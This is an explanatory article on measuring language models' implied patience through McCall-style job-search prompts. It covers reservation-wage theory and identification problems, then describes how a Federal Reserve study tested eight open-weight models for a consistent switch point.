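# Job-search experiments with language models: reservation wages, stopping rules and what they reveal

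## The job-search problem and the reservation wage

Job-search experiments with language models use a problem from labour economics. A researcher tells a model that it is an unemployed worker, offers it a job at a certain daily wage and asks for a yes or a no. The researcher repeats the question with other wages to find the point where the answers change from no to yes. An economic theory more than fifty years old links this point to how the searcher weighs later income against income now. Researchers hope to use the theory to infer, from a model's answers, the preferences it acts on.

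Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues at the Federal Reserve and Stanford ran the main experiment of this kind in *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026). Their basic prompt begins "You are a worker in a labor market." The worker is unemployed and receives a benefit and a job offer every day. Accepting an offer ends the benefit and fixes the wage permanently. The worker should maximise lifetime income, and faces a stated chance of dying in any given period. The prompt gives the mean and standard deviation of the offers, which follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and ends its description with today's wage. The model must answer "yes" or "no" in a fixed format.

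A researcher learns very little from a single accepted offer, since nearly anyone would take 250 a day over a benefit of 100. The lowest wage a model will accept is more informative, and Cook and colleagues wanted to use it to measure patience. They expected to find little patience, because developers train chat models to give a satisfying answer straight away, on limited information and without a string of follow-up questions. They suspected that, as a side effect of this training, a model in the role of an economic agent might also take the first decent offer, and they used the job-search task to measure this tendency.

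### McCall's model

The task goes back to McCall's *Economics of Information and Job Search* (1970), which applied optimal stopping theory (the mathematics of when to quit looking and take what is on offer) to unemployment. McCall assumed that a person who turns down a job may be using the time productively, because searching itself yields a return.

In the version that economists now teach, and that Cook and colleagues used, a worker without a job receives a benefit b and one wage offer w each period. The offers are independent draws from a distribution that the worker knows. If the worker accepts an offer, the job is permanent, the wage never changes and the search ends. If the worker refuses, the offer is lost, and the worker receives the benefit for that period and a new offer in the next. There are no savings, and the worker is risk-neutral, meaning that only expected income matters.

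The remaining part is the discount factor β, the weight on income one period later relative to income now. With β = 0.9, a payment of 100 next period is worth 90 today, and a payment of 100 two periods away is worth 81. A searcher with β = 1 values future income as much as present income, while one with β = 0 values only present income.

McCall's own first model looks different, which can confuse anyone who goes back to the paper. It contains no discounting. Each further offer costs the searcher a fixed amount c, and an offer x stands for the value of a whole job, not for one day's pay. The searcher should take the first job worth more than a "critical value" ε, which solves

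c = E[max(x − ε, 0)]

where E means the average over all the offers that might come. The left side is the cost of generating one more offer, and the right side is the expected gain from having it. Discounting enters only in McCall's second model, along with jobs of uncertain length. Economists later wrote the benefit and the discount factor into the simple model and called the critical value a reservation wage, but the balance of cost against gain is McCall's.

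The assumption that the worker knows the offer distribution does a lot of work. McCall showed that a searcher who overrates the market sets the critical value too high and stays unemployed longer than planned, while an overly pessimistic one stops too soon or never starts. Research on real job seekers often drops the assumption for this reason. *Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance* (2026), for instance, extends McCall's model to people with mistaken beliefs about wages, who also choose how hard to search. The language-model experiments go the other way and print the distribution in the prompt. In principle, then, a model that stops early cannot do so because it has the wrong idea of what wages are out there. (Whether it uses the information correctly is another matter.)

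### Why the best policy is one number

Accepting a wage w yields w now, βw next period, β²w after that, and so on without end. The sum is

w + βw + β²w + … = w/(1 − β)

At β = 0.95, a permanent job is worth twenty times its wage for one period.

The value of refusing is harder to write down, because it depends on what the worker will do with offers that have not yet come. Richard Bellman's method, dynamic programming, deals with this by giving the unknown a name. Let v(w) be the most that an unemployed worker can expect, in discounted income, with an offer of w in hand. Then

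v(w) = max{ w/(1 − β), b + β·E[v(w′)] }

where w′ is the next offer. This is the Bellman equation for the problem. Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, call the first term in the braces the stopping value and the second the continuation value. The function v appears on both sides, which looks circular but isn't a defect: the value of waiting today depends on the value of choosing well tomorrow, and only one function makes the two agree.

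Today's wage offer, w, affects the stopping value but not the continuation value. A worker who refuses 120 and a worker who refuses 190 face the same prospects tomorrow, because the refused offer is gone and the next one is independent of it. As w rises, the value of accepting therefore rises in a straight line while the value of refusing stays flat. The two lines cross once, at the reservation wage w*, which is the lowest offer the worker will take. Throughout the search, the worker should refuse any offer below w* and accept the first one at or above it.

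Finding it takes a little algebra. At w* the two options are equal, so the continuation value must be w*/(1 − β). Tomorrow the worker will take the offer if it beats w* and otherwise hold something worth exactly as much as a job at w*, so the value of tomorrow's position is max(w′, w*)/(1 − β). Putting both into the Bellman equation gives

w*/(1 − β) = b + [β/(1 − β)]·E[max(w′, w*)]

The larger of w′ and w* equals w* plus whatever amount, if any, w′ exceeds it by. Substituting that and collecting the terms in w* leaves

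w* − b = [β/(1 − β)]·E[max(w′ − w*, 0)]

The course note *Lecture 4* (2014) has the same equation with an integral in place of the expectation.

The left side is the cost of one more draw. A worker who turns down an offer of exactly w* gives up w* today and gets b, so waiting a day costs the difference. The right side is the expected gain from the next offer. If that offer is below w*, the worker refuses it and the excess over w* counts as zero. The average excess is the expected improvement in the daily wage. The worker would receive this improvement every period from tomorrow on, so the right side multiplies it by β/(1 − β), the present value of one unit per period starting tomorrow.

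The cost side rises with w* and the gain side falls, since offers are less likely to beat a higher reservation wage, so the equation has only one solution. For the same reason, the reservation wage rises with the benefit and with patience. QuantEcon's *Job Search I*, an online lecture with code, confirms this by computing the reservation wage over a grid of values for both.

### When the process may end

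In the prompt, the worker may die in any period. Suppose the probability of death is p each period, regardless of how long the search has lasted. The worker then receives next period's income only with probability 1 − p, so its expected value today is β(1 − p) times the amount. The equations above stay the same except that β(1 − p), the effective discount factor, replaces every β. Cook and colleagues took the constant risk of death from Olivier Blanchard's 1985 "perpetual youth" model, in which people face the same risk at every age.

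A researcher can infer only the product of β and the daily survival probability from a searcher's choices. A searcher with β = 0.95 who is certain to survive accepts and refuses exactly the same offers as a fully patient searcher with a 5% chance of dying each day. To measure patience separately, the researcher divides the product by the survival probability given in the prompt, assuming that the model accepted that probability as stated.

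If a scenario has the same risk of ending each day, a worker on day 50 faces the same future as on day 1, so the reservation wage stays the same. With a known last day, the reservation wage falls as that day approaches, because less time remains to benefit from a better job. Experimenters who want a single threshold per scenario therefore have good reason to use a constant risk.

### A worked example

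Take a benefit of 100 a day, offers with mean 150 and standard deviation 30, a 5% chance per day that the process ends, and no other discounting. The effective discount factor is 1 × 0.95 = 0.95, and β/(1 − β) is 0.95/0.05 = 19. (The process lasts twenty days on average, counting today, which leaves nineteen in which to enjoy an improvement.) The equation becomes

w* − 100 = 19·E[max(w′ − w*, 0)]

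For normally distributed offers the expected excess has a formula. Let z = (w* − 150)/30, the distance of the threshold from the mean in standard deviations. Then

E[max(w′ − w*, 0)] = 30·[φ(z) − z·(1 − Φ(z))]

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. No rearrangement isolates w*, so the practical way is to try values until cost and gain meet.

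| Trial threshold | Cost of one more draw | Expected excess of next offer | Gain (excess × 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 11.97 | 227.4 |
| 160 | 60 | 7.63 | 144.9 |
| 170 | 70 | 4.53 | 86.1 |
| 173 | 73 | 3.82 | 72.6 |
| 180 | 80 | 2.50 | 47.5 |

At a wage of 170, another draw is worth more than it costs, and at 173 it is worth slightly less. Its value equals its cost at 172.9, so the reservation wage is about 173. As a check, at 172.9 z is 22.9/30, or 0.764, φ(z) is 0.298, and 1 − Φ(z) is 0.222. The bracket is therefore 0.298 − 0.764 × 0.222 = 0.128. Multiplying by 30 gives 3.84, and multiplying that by 19 gives 72.9, which matches 172.9 − 100.

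QuantEcon's lecture describes a method that reaches the same answer by iterating on a single number. In wage terms, the method starts with any guess and repeatedly replaces it with 0.05 × 100 plus 0.95 times the average of whichever is larger, the next offer or the current guess. Starting from 150, the guess rises to 158.9, then 163.6, then 166.5, and eventually settles at 172.9.

This reservation wage is higher than many people would guess. The worker turns down an average offer, even though it would pay 50% more than the benefit, and accepts only about 22% of offers. If the process lasts, an acceptable offer takes four or five offers to arrive on average, and the accepted wage averages about 190. There is a roughly 15% chance that the process ends before the worker has taken any job.

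A model that accepts an offer slightly below the reservation wage loses little money, though. Accepting 170 is worth 170 × 20 = 3,400, while refusing it and then choosing well has an expected value of about 3,459, so the mistake costs less than 2%. Accepting 150 is worth 3,000, a loss of about 13%.

Two changes to the example show how much the ending rule matters. Without the 5% risk, and with β still at 1, there is no reservation wage. A fully patient worker with unlimited time should reject every offer, because a normal distribution has no upper limit and a better offer will eventually come. The second change keeps the 5% risk but adds a deadline, so the worker has at most two days. Sargent and Stachurski work through a two-period problem of this kind, and with the example's numbers their formula gives a threshold of about 125 on the first day. On the last day, the worker should accept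 any offer above 100.

The example assumes no impatience because the goal in the prompt is to maximise lifetime income, with no interest rate or preference for early money. With these numbers, the correct reservation wage is therefore 173. If a model starts accepting offers at 150, an economist who attributes this to a low β is offering an interpretation, since faulty arithmetic could produce the same threshold.

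### From choices to preferences, and why it matters

Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. Paul Samuelson developed the idea in the 1930s and 1940s, and Sydney Afriat later turned it into a formal test. It relies on what people choose rather than what they say they want. If the choices are consistent enough, some set of preferences could have produced them, and the economist can treat the chooser as if it had those preferences. Cook and colleagues apply this to language models while denying that the models want anything in the human sense. Treating a model as if it had preferences is enough to predict its choices, provided they are consistent. A model that accepts 140 and refuses 180 in the same scenario has no threshold to put into the equation. Experimenters therefore have to establish whether a model follows a reservation wage before they can infer anything about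 β.

In a footnote, Cook and colleagues suggest the term "preference audit" for routinely placing a model in a familiar economic task, estimating the goals its choices imply, and tracking those goals over time. A bank could run the example above on each new version of the model it uses. If the point where the model switches from no to yes moved from 170 to 150, the bank would know that the new version settles sooner, even if both versions scored the same on every accuracy test. The audit is still only a proposal, and its value depends on whether a threshold measured in one scenario holds in another.

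The practical reason to try this is that people have started to give models decisions with this structure. Cook and colleagues have in mind financial advice, trading and policy analysis, where a model might forecast well and still choose badly for its user. Shopping is a more everyday example. According to The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?* (2026), shopping agents (programs that act for a buyer) now compare products, draw up shortlists and track prices over time to buy at the right moment. An agent tracking a price has to decide when to stop waiting and buy, as in McCall's problem, except that it waits for a low price instead of a high wage. The match is loose, since a shopper can often go back to an earlier offer and seldom knows the full distribution of prices.

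For now, people mostly make the final decision on what AI agents buy. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which opened to a limited group of US subscribers in November 2026, lets agents pay, but the user has to confirm each purchase. Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) reports that the company plans to let users set spending limits, product categories or time windows within which an agent can buy more independently. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a survey in which 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first.

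Asking the user to confirm a purchase is less useful for catching a search that stopped too early than for catching other mistakes, because the user sees the item the agent chose but not the offers it would have found by searching longer. Ordinary tests of shopping agents may also miss early stopping. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox?* describes a Visa study of 22 models in which agents failed in about 43% of runs, and in more than half of those failures they bought something that did not match the customer's request. An agent that settles too early on a product that does match would probably pass.

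## What a stopping point can show about patience, risk attitude and search cost

An economist can infer patience from a stopping point by solving the reservation-wage equation for β. The prompt gives the benefit, the offer distribution and the chance that the process ends, and the model's answers give the threshold. β is then the only unknown, provided that the searcher cares only about expected income and bears no cost beyond those in the prompt. Cook and colleagues made both assumptions when they estimated β, and the most serious doubts about such an estimate are about whether these assumptions hold.

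### From a threshold to a discount factor

Let G stand for the expected excess of the next offer over the threshold, and B for the effective discount factor β(1 − p). The reservation-wage equation is then

w* − b = [B/(1 − B)]·G

and solving it for the discount factor gives

B = (w* − b)/(w* − b + G) and β = B/(1 − p)

The baseline example has a benefit of 100, offers with mean 150 and standard deviation 30, and a 5% daily chance of ending. If a model refuses every offer below 145 and accepts every offer above it, its threshold is 5 below the mean, so z = −5/30 = −0.167, φ(z) = 0.393 and 1 − Φ(z) = 0.566. The expected excess is 30 × (0.393 + 0.167 × 0.566) = 14.63, and one more draw costs 145 − 100 = 45. So B = 45/(45 + 14.63) = 0.755, and dividing by the 0.95 daily chance of continuing gives β = 0.79.

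| Switch from no to yes at | Cost of one more draw | Expected excess (G) | Effective discount factor (B) | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 41.27 | 0.195 | 0.21 |
| 130 | 30 | 24.53 | 0.550 | 0.58 |
| 145 | 45 | 14.63 | 0.755 | 0.79 |
| 150 | 50 | 11.97 | 0.807 | 0.85 |
| 160 | 60 | 7.63 | 0.887 | 0.93 |
| 170 | 70 | 4.53 | 0.939 | 0.99 |
| 180 | 80 | 2.50 | 0.970 | 1.02 |

A β of 0.79 is less patient than it may sound, because the period here is one day. A searcher with that β would trade 100 payable in a week for about 20 now.

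Some thresholds fit no admissible β. A threshold of 180 would imply valuing tomorrow's income above today's. Risk aversion and hidden search costs can't explain it either, because both lower the threshold from 173. A threshold below 100 means accepting a permanent wage lower than the benefit given up. The left side of the equation is then negative, and the right side can't be negative for any β between 0 and 1. Risk aversion can't explain this choice, because refusing every offer would pay more with certainty. Within the search model, only an unstated cost of refusing could justify it, though a mistake is the likelier explanation.

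β rises unevenly as the threshold goes from 100 to 173. Moving the threshold from 100 to 110 raises β from 0 to 0.21, while moving it from 160 to 170 adds only about 0.05. When the threshold is close to the benefit, a searcher gives up little by holding out and the next offer will probably be much better, so only a very impatient searcher would stop there. Experimenters test a limited list of wages, so they can only place β within a range. If the list goes up in tens and a model refuses 110 but accepts 120, β could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.40. If it refuses 160 but accepts 170, the range is 0.93 to 0.99. The second range is narrower but not necessarily more informative, because it covers daily interest rates from about 7% down to about 1%.

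### Three explanations for a threshold of 145

Suppose now that the worker is fully patient, with β = 1, but dislikes risk. Economists represent this with a utility function, which converts income into satisfaction and flattens as income rises. A common choice is constant relative risk aversion, u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where γ = 0 means risk neutrality and a larger γ means more aversion. If the worker can't save, and so lives each day on that day's income, utility simply replaces income in the equation:

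u(w*) − u(b) = 19·E[max(u(w′) − u(w*), 0)]

The 19 is again 0.95/0.05. Inserting the utility function and multiplying both sides by (γ − 1)·w*^(γ−1) gives

(w*/b)^(γ−1) − 1 = 19·E[1 − (w*/w′)^(γ−1), counting only offers above w*]

The average on the right needs numerical integration. At a threshold of 145 and γ = 5, the left side is 3.42 and the right side is 19 × 0.239 = 4.55, so the worker would still refuse 145. At γ = 6, the two sides are 5.41 and 19 × 0.275 = 5.22, so the worker would accept. The two sides are equal at γ = 5.9. A worker with this γ is very risk-averse and would swap a coin toss between wages of 100 and 200 for a certain wage of 114.

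A third worker is patient and risk-neutral but bears a cost k, which the prompt doesn't mention, on every day of search. The benefit is then effectively 100 − k, and the equation becomes

145 − 100 + k = 19 × 14.63 = 278

so k = 233. Taken literally, this is a strange number, because it makes a day of search worth −133. But if training makes models settle quickly, as Cook and colleagues suspected, that would fit a cost for each extra round at least as well as it fits a low β.

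So a single threshold of 145 is compatible with β = 0.79, with γ = 5.9, with a hidden cost of 233 a day, and with infinitely many combinations of the three. A risk-neutral searcher with β = 0.9 and a hidden cost of 41 stops at 145, and so does one with β = 0.95 and a cost of 90. Even a searcher with β = 0, who ignores the future, will wait for 145 if refusing an offer brings an unstated reward worth 45.

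A stopping point can also reflect mistaken beliefs about the scenario. A patient, risk-neutral worker who treats the 5% chance of ending as about 25% stops at 145, as does one who believes that offers average 114. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, showed how experience could make a worker this pessimistic. Their worker doesn't realise that layoffs are more frequent when jobs are harder to find, so she underrates her chances of finding new work and accepts wages that are too low. A language model has no such history of layoffs, but wage patterns in its training data might still lead it to give too little weight to the mean stated in the prompt.

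The preference a threshold appears to reveal also depends on the researcher's tradition. Models of consumer search usually treat the threshold as a measure of search cost. *An MPEC Estimator for the Sequential Search Model* (Koiso and Otani, 2024) uses a standard version with no discount factor, in which the shopper pays to inspect each product and the threshold is the value at which the expected gain above it equals the cost of inspection. If the offers in the example were one-off prizes instead of daily wages, a researcher using that model would infer a cost of 14.63 per draw from a threshold of 145, and could infer nothing about patience.

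### What economists can learn from job-search records

Econometricians call this a problem of identification. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, defines it as whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would produce the same observations. The classic treatment for job search is *New Methods for Analyzing Structural Models of Labor Force Dynamics* (1982), in which Flinn and Heckman asked what a researcher can learn from records of how long people were unemployed and what wage they accepted.

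Records of accepted wages contain no refused offers, but Flinn and Heckman pointed out that they can still be used to estimate the reservation wage, because in a large sample of similar workers the lowest accepted wage comes arbitrarily close to it. One misrecorded wage can ruin that estimate, so they also suggested averaging several of the lowest. The part of the offer distribution below the reservation wage is harder to estimate, because workers turn those offers down and the records don't show how many there were. A researcher can't tell a market with many bad offers from one with few offers of any kind without assuming a shape for the distribution. Assuming a normal distribution makes it possible to reconstruct the missing part, but assuming a Pareto distribution, which has a long upper tail, doesn't. Flinn and Heckman also found that their estimates were sensitive to the shape they assumed.

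The job-search prompt avoids all this. It states the distribution, delivers exactly one offer a day, and lets the researcher observe refusals as well as acceptances. What remains is the relation between search cost and discounting. In Flinn and Heckman's model, the reservation wage satisfies

c + R = (λ/r)·E[max(x − R, 0)]

where R is the reservation wage, c the cost of search, λ the rate at which offers arrive, r the interest rate and x the wage offered. Even with R, λ and the distribution in hand, this is one equation with two unknowns, c and r. Flinn and Heckman took r as known and solved for c, and remarked in a footnote that a researcher who knew c could solve for r. Cook and colleagues did the latter, with the stated benefit in place of the cost. Neither team could estimate risk aversion from the equation, because both assumed that workers maximise income.

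Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, proved a much more general result for problems in which people repeatedly choose among a few options with later consequences, such as whether to retire. Suppose a researcher observes how often people choose each option in each situation, and how situations change. The researcher can fix any discount factor in advance and still find payoffs that fit the choices perfectly. A person who plans decades ahead and one who considers only today can therefore produce identical data if their tastes differ in the right way. The searcher with β = 0 and a reward of 45 for refusing is a small example.

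Magnac and Thesmar showed that including a choice that ends the process for good, such as accepting a permanent job, doesn't solve this problem by itself. A known last date, which a job search could easily have, doesn't solve it either unless the researcher assumes more about payoffs along the way.

Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that researchers usually fix β at a plausible value such as 0.95. They also discuss Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018), who showed that researchers can recover a single β from the data if they assume a functional form for payoffs. The inversion above depends on such an assumption, that utility is linear in income.

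A more attractive approach is to find something that changes the future while leaving today's payoffs alone. Abbring and Daljord give the example of game consoles: better games expected next year make it more attractive to wait, but don't change what a console offers today. If buyers hardly react to such news, they care little about the future. Magnac and Thesmar had already proved that a condition of this type can identify β, but theirs applied to a composite of present and future values. Abbring and Daljord objected that researchers can seldom check such a condition and often mistake it for the simpler one about today's payoffs. They found that the simpler condition generally narrows β to a short list of candidates, not to a single value. Optimal stopping problems are an exception, and there it does yield one β. Job search is an optimal stopping problem, so the theory is kinder to it than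 to most dynamic choices. (The result still takes the payoff from one of the options as known, up to a constant.)

Inferring patience from a stopping point requires knowing the payoff distribution. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, considered a person who decides each day whether to complete a task before a deadline. They showed that if the researcher sees only when people finish, and finishing becomes more likely as the deadline nears, then for any time preference, some payoff distribution would fit the data. Stating the distribution in the prompt removes this ambiguity to the extent that the model accepts it as true.

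### Experiments that would separate patience, risk aversion and cost

An experimenter who writes the prompts can create the variation that econometricians have to look for. The table shows the lowest wage that each of the three workers who stop at 145 should accept after a change to the scenario. The last two rows replace the search with a simple choice.

| Scenario | Impatient (β = 0.79) | Risk-averse (γ = 5.9) | Hidden cost (233 a day) |
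|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 145 | 145 | 145 |
| Daily chance of ending falls from 5% to 1% | 148 | 166 | 176 |
| Standard deviation of offers rises from 30 to 60 | 160 | 149 | 168 |
| Stated cost of 20 for each day of search | 138 | 128 | 143 |
| Last day, with one offer left | 100 | 100 | any wage |
| Certain wage equal in value to 100 today and 150 from tomorrow | 138 | 142 | 148 |
| Certain wage equal in value to a coin toss between 100 and 200 | 150 | 114 | 150 |

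Lowering the chance of ending from 5% to 1% makes the expected future longer, which matters a great deal to the two patient workers and very little to the impatient one, who already gives most of that future little weight. This is probably the best single test of patience, but it assumes that the model uses the stated probability as given and responds to the change.

A wider spread of offers makes search more valuable, because the worker can refuse the bad offers and keep the good ones. The risk-averse worker gains least, since flattening utility makes a wage of 250 little better than one of 200. With two spreads, a researcher can work out patience and hidden cost together, as long as the worker is risk-neutral. Subtracting one threshold equation from the other removes both b and k:

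B/(1 − B) = (difference in thresholds)/(difference in G)

For the impatient worker, this ratio is (159.7 − 145)/(19.41 − 14.63) = 3.08, which gives β = 0.79. Substituting that into either equation gives a hidden cost of zero. For the worker with the hidden cost, the ratio is (168.4 − 145)/(15.86 − 14.63) = 19, which gives β = 1 and a cost of 233. However, the cost estimate is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the researcher measures the second threshold as 167.4 instead of 168.4, β falls only to 0.98, but the cost falls to 160. The method also gives nonsensical estimates for the risk-averse worker, with a β of 0.31 and a hidden reward of 39 for refusing offers, so the researcher needs a separate measure of risk attitude.

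Stating a search cost works on a similar principle. A cost of 20 a day barely lowers a patient worker's threshold, because it is small next to a long stream of future wages, but it lowers an impatient worker's by 7. The comparison assumes that the model treats a stated cost the same way as any unstated cost it may already act on. Risk aversion complicates the comparison because the risk-averse worker, left with only 80 a day to live on, reacts most strongly.

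On the last day, patience and risk attitude don't affect the choice, because no days remain and the worker is choosing between two certain amounts. Anyone who accepts a wage below 100 must then be avoiding something about refusal itself or making a mistake. Abbring and Daljord describe a study of phone plans that used this logic to infer payoffs from the final period and the discount factor from the period before it. This approach also assumes that payoffs stay the same over time. If a model accepts low wages on earlier days to avoid prolonging the task, it might have no reason to do so on the last day, when the task ends whatever it answers. The test would then miss this search cost.

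To infer a worker's patience, β, from a choice about riskless delay, a researcher also has to know how curved the worker's utility function is. The impatient worker would take 138 a day from today over 100 today and 150 a day from tomorrow. The risk-averse worker would take 142, although the only uncertainty is a 5% chance of ending that affects both options equally. The curvature that makes this worker avoid gambles also makes a day of low pay now hard to bear.

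The coin toss can measure the model's attitude to risk separately from its patience, because both options start today and last equally long. Applying that measure to a search assumes that the model's attitude to an explicit gamble carries over to a task where the risk is less visible. A researcher would need to test this assumption.

Letting the worker return to refused offers, which economists call recall, would not separate the three explanations. In the baseline scenario the threshold never changes, so an offer that was too low on Monday is still too low on Friday, and all three workers' thresholds stay at 145. With a two-day deadline, recall raises a patient, risk-neutral worker's first-day threshold, but only from 124.6 to 126.1. A recall condition is more useful for checking whether something besides patience, risk aversion and search cost affects the model's choices. If a model becomes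 much choosier when it can go back, those three factors can't fully explain its behavior, and it may be reacting to the prospect of losing an offer.

Cook and colleagues varied the benefit, the mean and spread of offers, and the chance of ending. They solved for β separately in each setting, always assuming risk neutrality and no hidden cost, and then checked whether the estimates depended on the setting. This is a fair test of those assumptions, because if they are wrong, the estimated β changes from one setting to another. For the worker with the hidden cost, their method would give a β of 0.79 at baseline, 0.85 with the wider spread and 0.97 with the 1% chance of ending. For the risk-averse worker, it would give 0.79, 0.70 and 0.93. Cook and colleagues partly acknowledged the problem, noting that the chance of ending adds risk to waiting and that a model may be responding to that risk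 rather than to the delay.

### Asking for the threshold outright

A researcher could skip the list of offers and ask the model for the lowest wage it would accept. This takes one question, and the answer isn't limited to the wages on a list. The answer is also theoretically useful because it expresses the value of continuing to search as a wage. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in an earlier version of their paper, found that observing this value alongside the choices lets a researcher narrow down time preferences that the choices alone don't determine.

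Asking a model for its threshold relies on a statement, whereas revealed preference was meant to rely on choices. A model can recognise a textbook problem, compute a threshold of 173, and still accept an offer of 150. Yes-or-no answers to a series of offers can also show inconsistencies that a single threshold can't, since a model may accept 140, refuse 160 and accept 170.

The two methods can differ even for a consistent chooser if its discounting isn't constant. Someone with present bias puts an extra penalty on everything that isn't immediate, and so may plan to be patient tomorrow and then not be. A worker might, for example, halve the value of all income after today but expect to be fully patient from tomorrow on. This worker would set a threshold of 173 for tomorrow but accept 169 today. The gap is small because one day's income matters little next to a permanent wage. For the same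 reason, present bias alone is a poor explanation for a threshold of 145, because the worker would have to value all later income at about 7% of today's. One threshold can't reveal present bias, but *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) separates the extra penalty from ordinary discounting by comparing choices made at different dates.

Language models allow a third method, which researchers can't use on people. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) made models answer investment questions with a single token (a word or piece of a word) and recorded the internal scores, or logits, from which a model's answer is drawn. The gap between two scores measures how strongly the model leans towards one answer. In the job-search task, a researcher could look for the wage at which "yes" and "no" have equal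 scores, without sampling hundreds of answers. This method works directly only for models whose internals researchers can inspect, and only for answers given without reasoning first.

Buchanan and Foster also point out a problem with estimating risk aversion from noisy choices. With some common utility functions, including ones with constant risk aversion, the difference in utility between two options shrinks towards zero as risk aversion grows. If the researcher assumes a fixed amount of noise, an extremely risk-averse chooser looks like a random one, and two very different values of γ can fit the same data. They avoided this by choosing a utility function in which the difference changes steadily with risk aversion. A job-search study that estimated γ from a model's occasional wrong answers would need a similar precaution.

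## Do models follow a reservation wage? The Federal Reserve experiment

Solving for β only makes sense if a model has a threshold, so Cook and colleagues spent much of their job-search experiment checking whether the models follow a reservation wage. The larger ones mostly do. But more than a third of the thresholds fit no value of β, and two models with extra training in reasoning did worse than the model they came from.

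### The models and the prompt

The job-search part covered eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They ranged from Mistral v0.3, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion. The others were AllenAI's OLMo 2 (13 billion), three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 (14 billion each), and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 (24 billion each). Two of the Phi 4 versions, Reasoning and Reasoning Plus, focus on maths and logic. Microsoft further improved the maths of Reasoning Plus with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The study also included Meta's much larger Llama 4 models, but only in games about dividing money.

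Cook and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude because their developers don't release the weights, which makes results hard for others to reproduce. They wanted models that a researcher could run on modest hardware, such as a single GPU. That's a reasonable choice for a first study, and some of their later tests required access to a model's internals. But the study provides no direct evidence about the systems most people use.

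Each "experiment" in this study combines one set of parameter values (the benefit, the mean and spread of the offers, and the chance of ending) with one list of wage offers and one wording of the story. The baseline wording is the job-search prompt already described, in which the aim is to maximise lifetime income. The risk of death appears twice in the prompt, as the chance of dying in any period and as the chance of surviving through tomorrow. There is no explicit statement that a refused offer is gone, but nothing suggests that the worker could go back to one.

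The model replies in a structured format with a single field, "action", which must be "yes" or "no", and the researchers repeat the question for every offer on the list. In the money-dividing games they sometimes also asked for a rationale, but in the job search they asked only for the action. A plain chat model therefore has to answer almost immediately, while a reasoning model normally writes out its working first.

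Many models recognised McCall's problem in early testing, so the team also wrote two versions that describe a sale instead of a job search. The pass counts below combine all three wordings. Cook and colleagues don't list the offers, the parameter values or the total number of experiments. But their regressions show that in some scenarios the benefit was higher than the average offer, so a sensible worker would turn down most offers.

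### How they tested for a threshold

Cook and colleagues first counted how often each model accepted an offer below the benefit, which an income-maximiser should never do. Nearly all the models did so at least sometimes, though larger models tended to do it less often. OLMo 2 also seldom made this mistake, but mainly because it accepted so few offers of any kind. Both Phi 4 reasoning variants made it more often than plain Phi 4.

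An income-maximising searcher in McCall's model would never accept an offer below the benefit. Nearly every language model would have failed a strict test of that rule, so the researchers allowed for "trembling-hand" errors, which are occasional choices on the wrong side of a model's own threshold. They described each experiment with three numbers: a switch point τ, the probability p₀ of accepting an offer below τ, and the probability p₁ of accepting an offer above it. A perfect reservation-wage searcher has p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 1.

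They estimated τ, p₀ and p₁ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed replies most probable. For any given τ, the best p₀ is the share of replies below τ that were yes, and the best p₁ is the same share above τ. The estimation therefore only requires trying each possible τ and keeping the one with the highest likelihood.

A model with a switch point always fits at least as well as one without, because it has more numbers to adjust. Cook and colleagues therefore also fitted a rival description with no switch, in which the model says yes with the same probability p at every wage, and compared the two with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

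BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

Here k is the number of adjustable values (three with a switch, one without), n is the number of replies and L is the likelihood. A lower BIC is better. Because the switch adds two adjustable values, it must raise ln(L) by more than ln(n) to lower the BIC.

The team counted an experiment as having a reservation wage only if it met three conditions. The description with a switch had to have the best BIC. The probability of acceptance had to rise at the switch, with p₀ below p₁, because a model that accepts low wages and refuses high ones also has a switch point. The error rate on each side of the switch had to be below 50%.

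The table applies these conditions to invented replies to a list of twenty offers, on the assumption that any slips are too scattered to move the switch point from its described position.

| Replies | BIC with a switch | BIC without | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No to the lower ten, yes to the upper ten | 9.0 | 30.7 | Threshold |
| The same, with one slip on each side | 22.0 | 30.7 | Threshold |
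| The same, with two slips on each side | 29.0 | 30.7 | Threshold, narrowly |
| The same, with three slips on each side | 33.4 | 30.7 | No threshold |
| Yes to six of the lower ten and all of the upper ten | 22.4 | 23.0 | Fails the 50% rule |
| No to the lowest offer, yes to the other nineteen | 9.0 | 10.9 | Threshold |

In a footnote, Cook and colleagues admit that the 50% rule is "largely due to author taste". They felt that a model which errs more than half the time on one side isn't following the theory, whatever the BIC comparison favours. Their choice has a limited effect because the rule only matters when errors fall mostly on one side, as in the fifth row. When errors are spread evenly over both sides, the BIC comparison is already stricter. It rejects an error rate of 30% with twenty offers, and anything much above 35% even with a hundred. The team doesn't report how many experiments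 failed the 50% rule, or how the results would change with a lower limit such as 20%.

The last row is more worrying because a model that refuses only the lowest offer passes all three conditions with a perfect score. It has a threshold in the statistical sense, but that threshold is probably far below the benefit.

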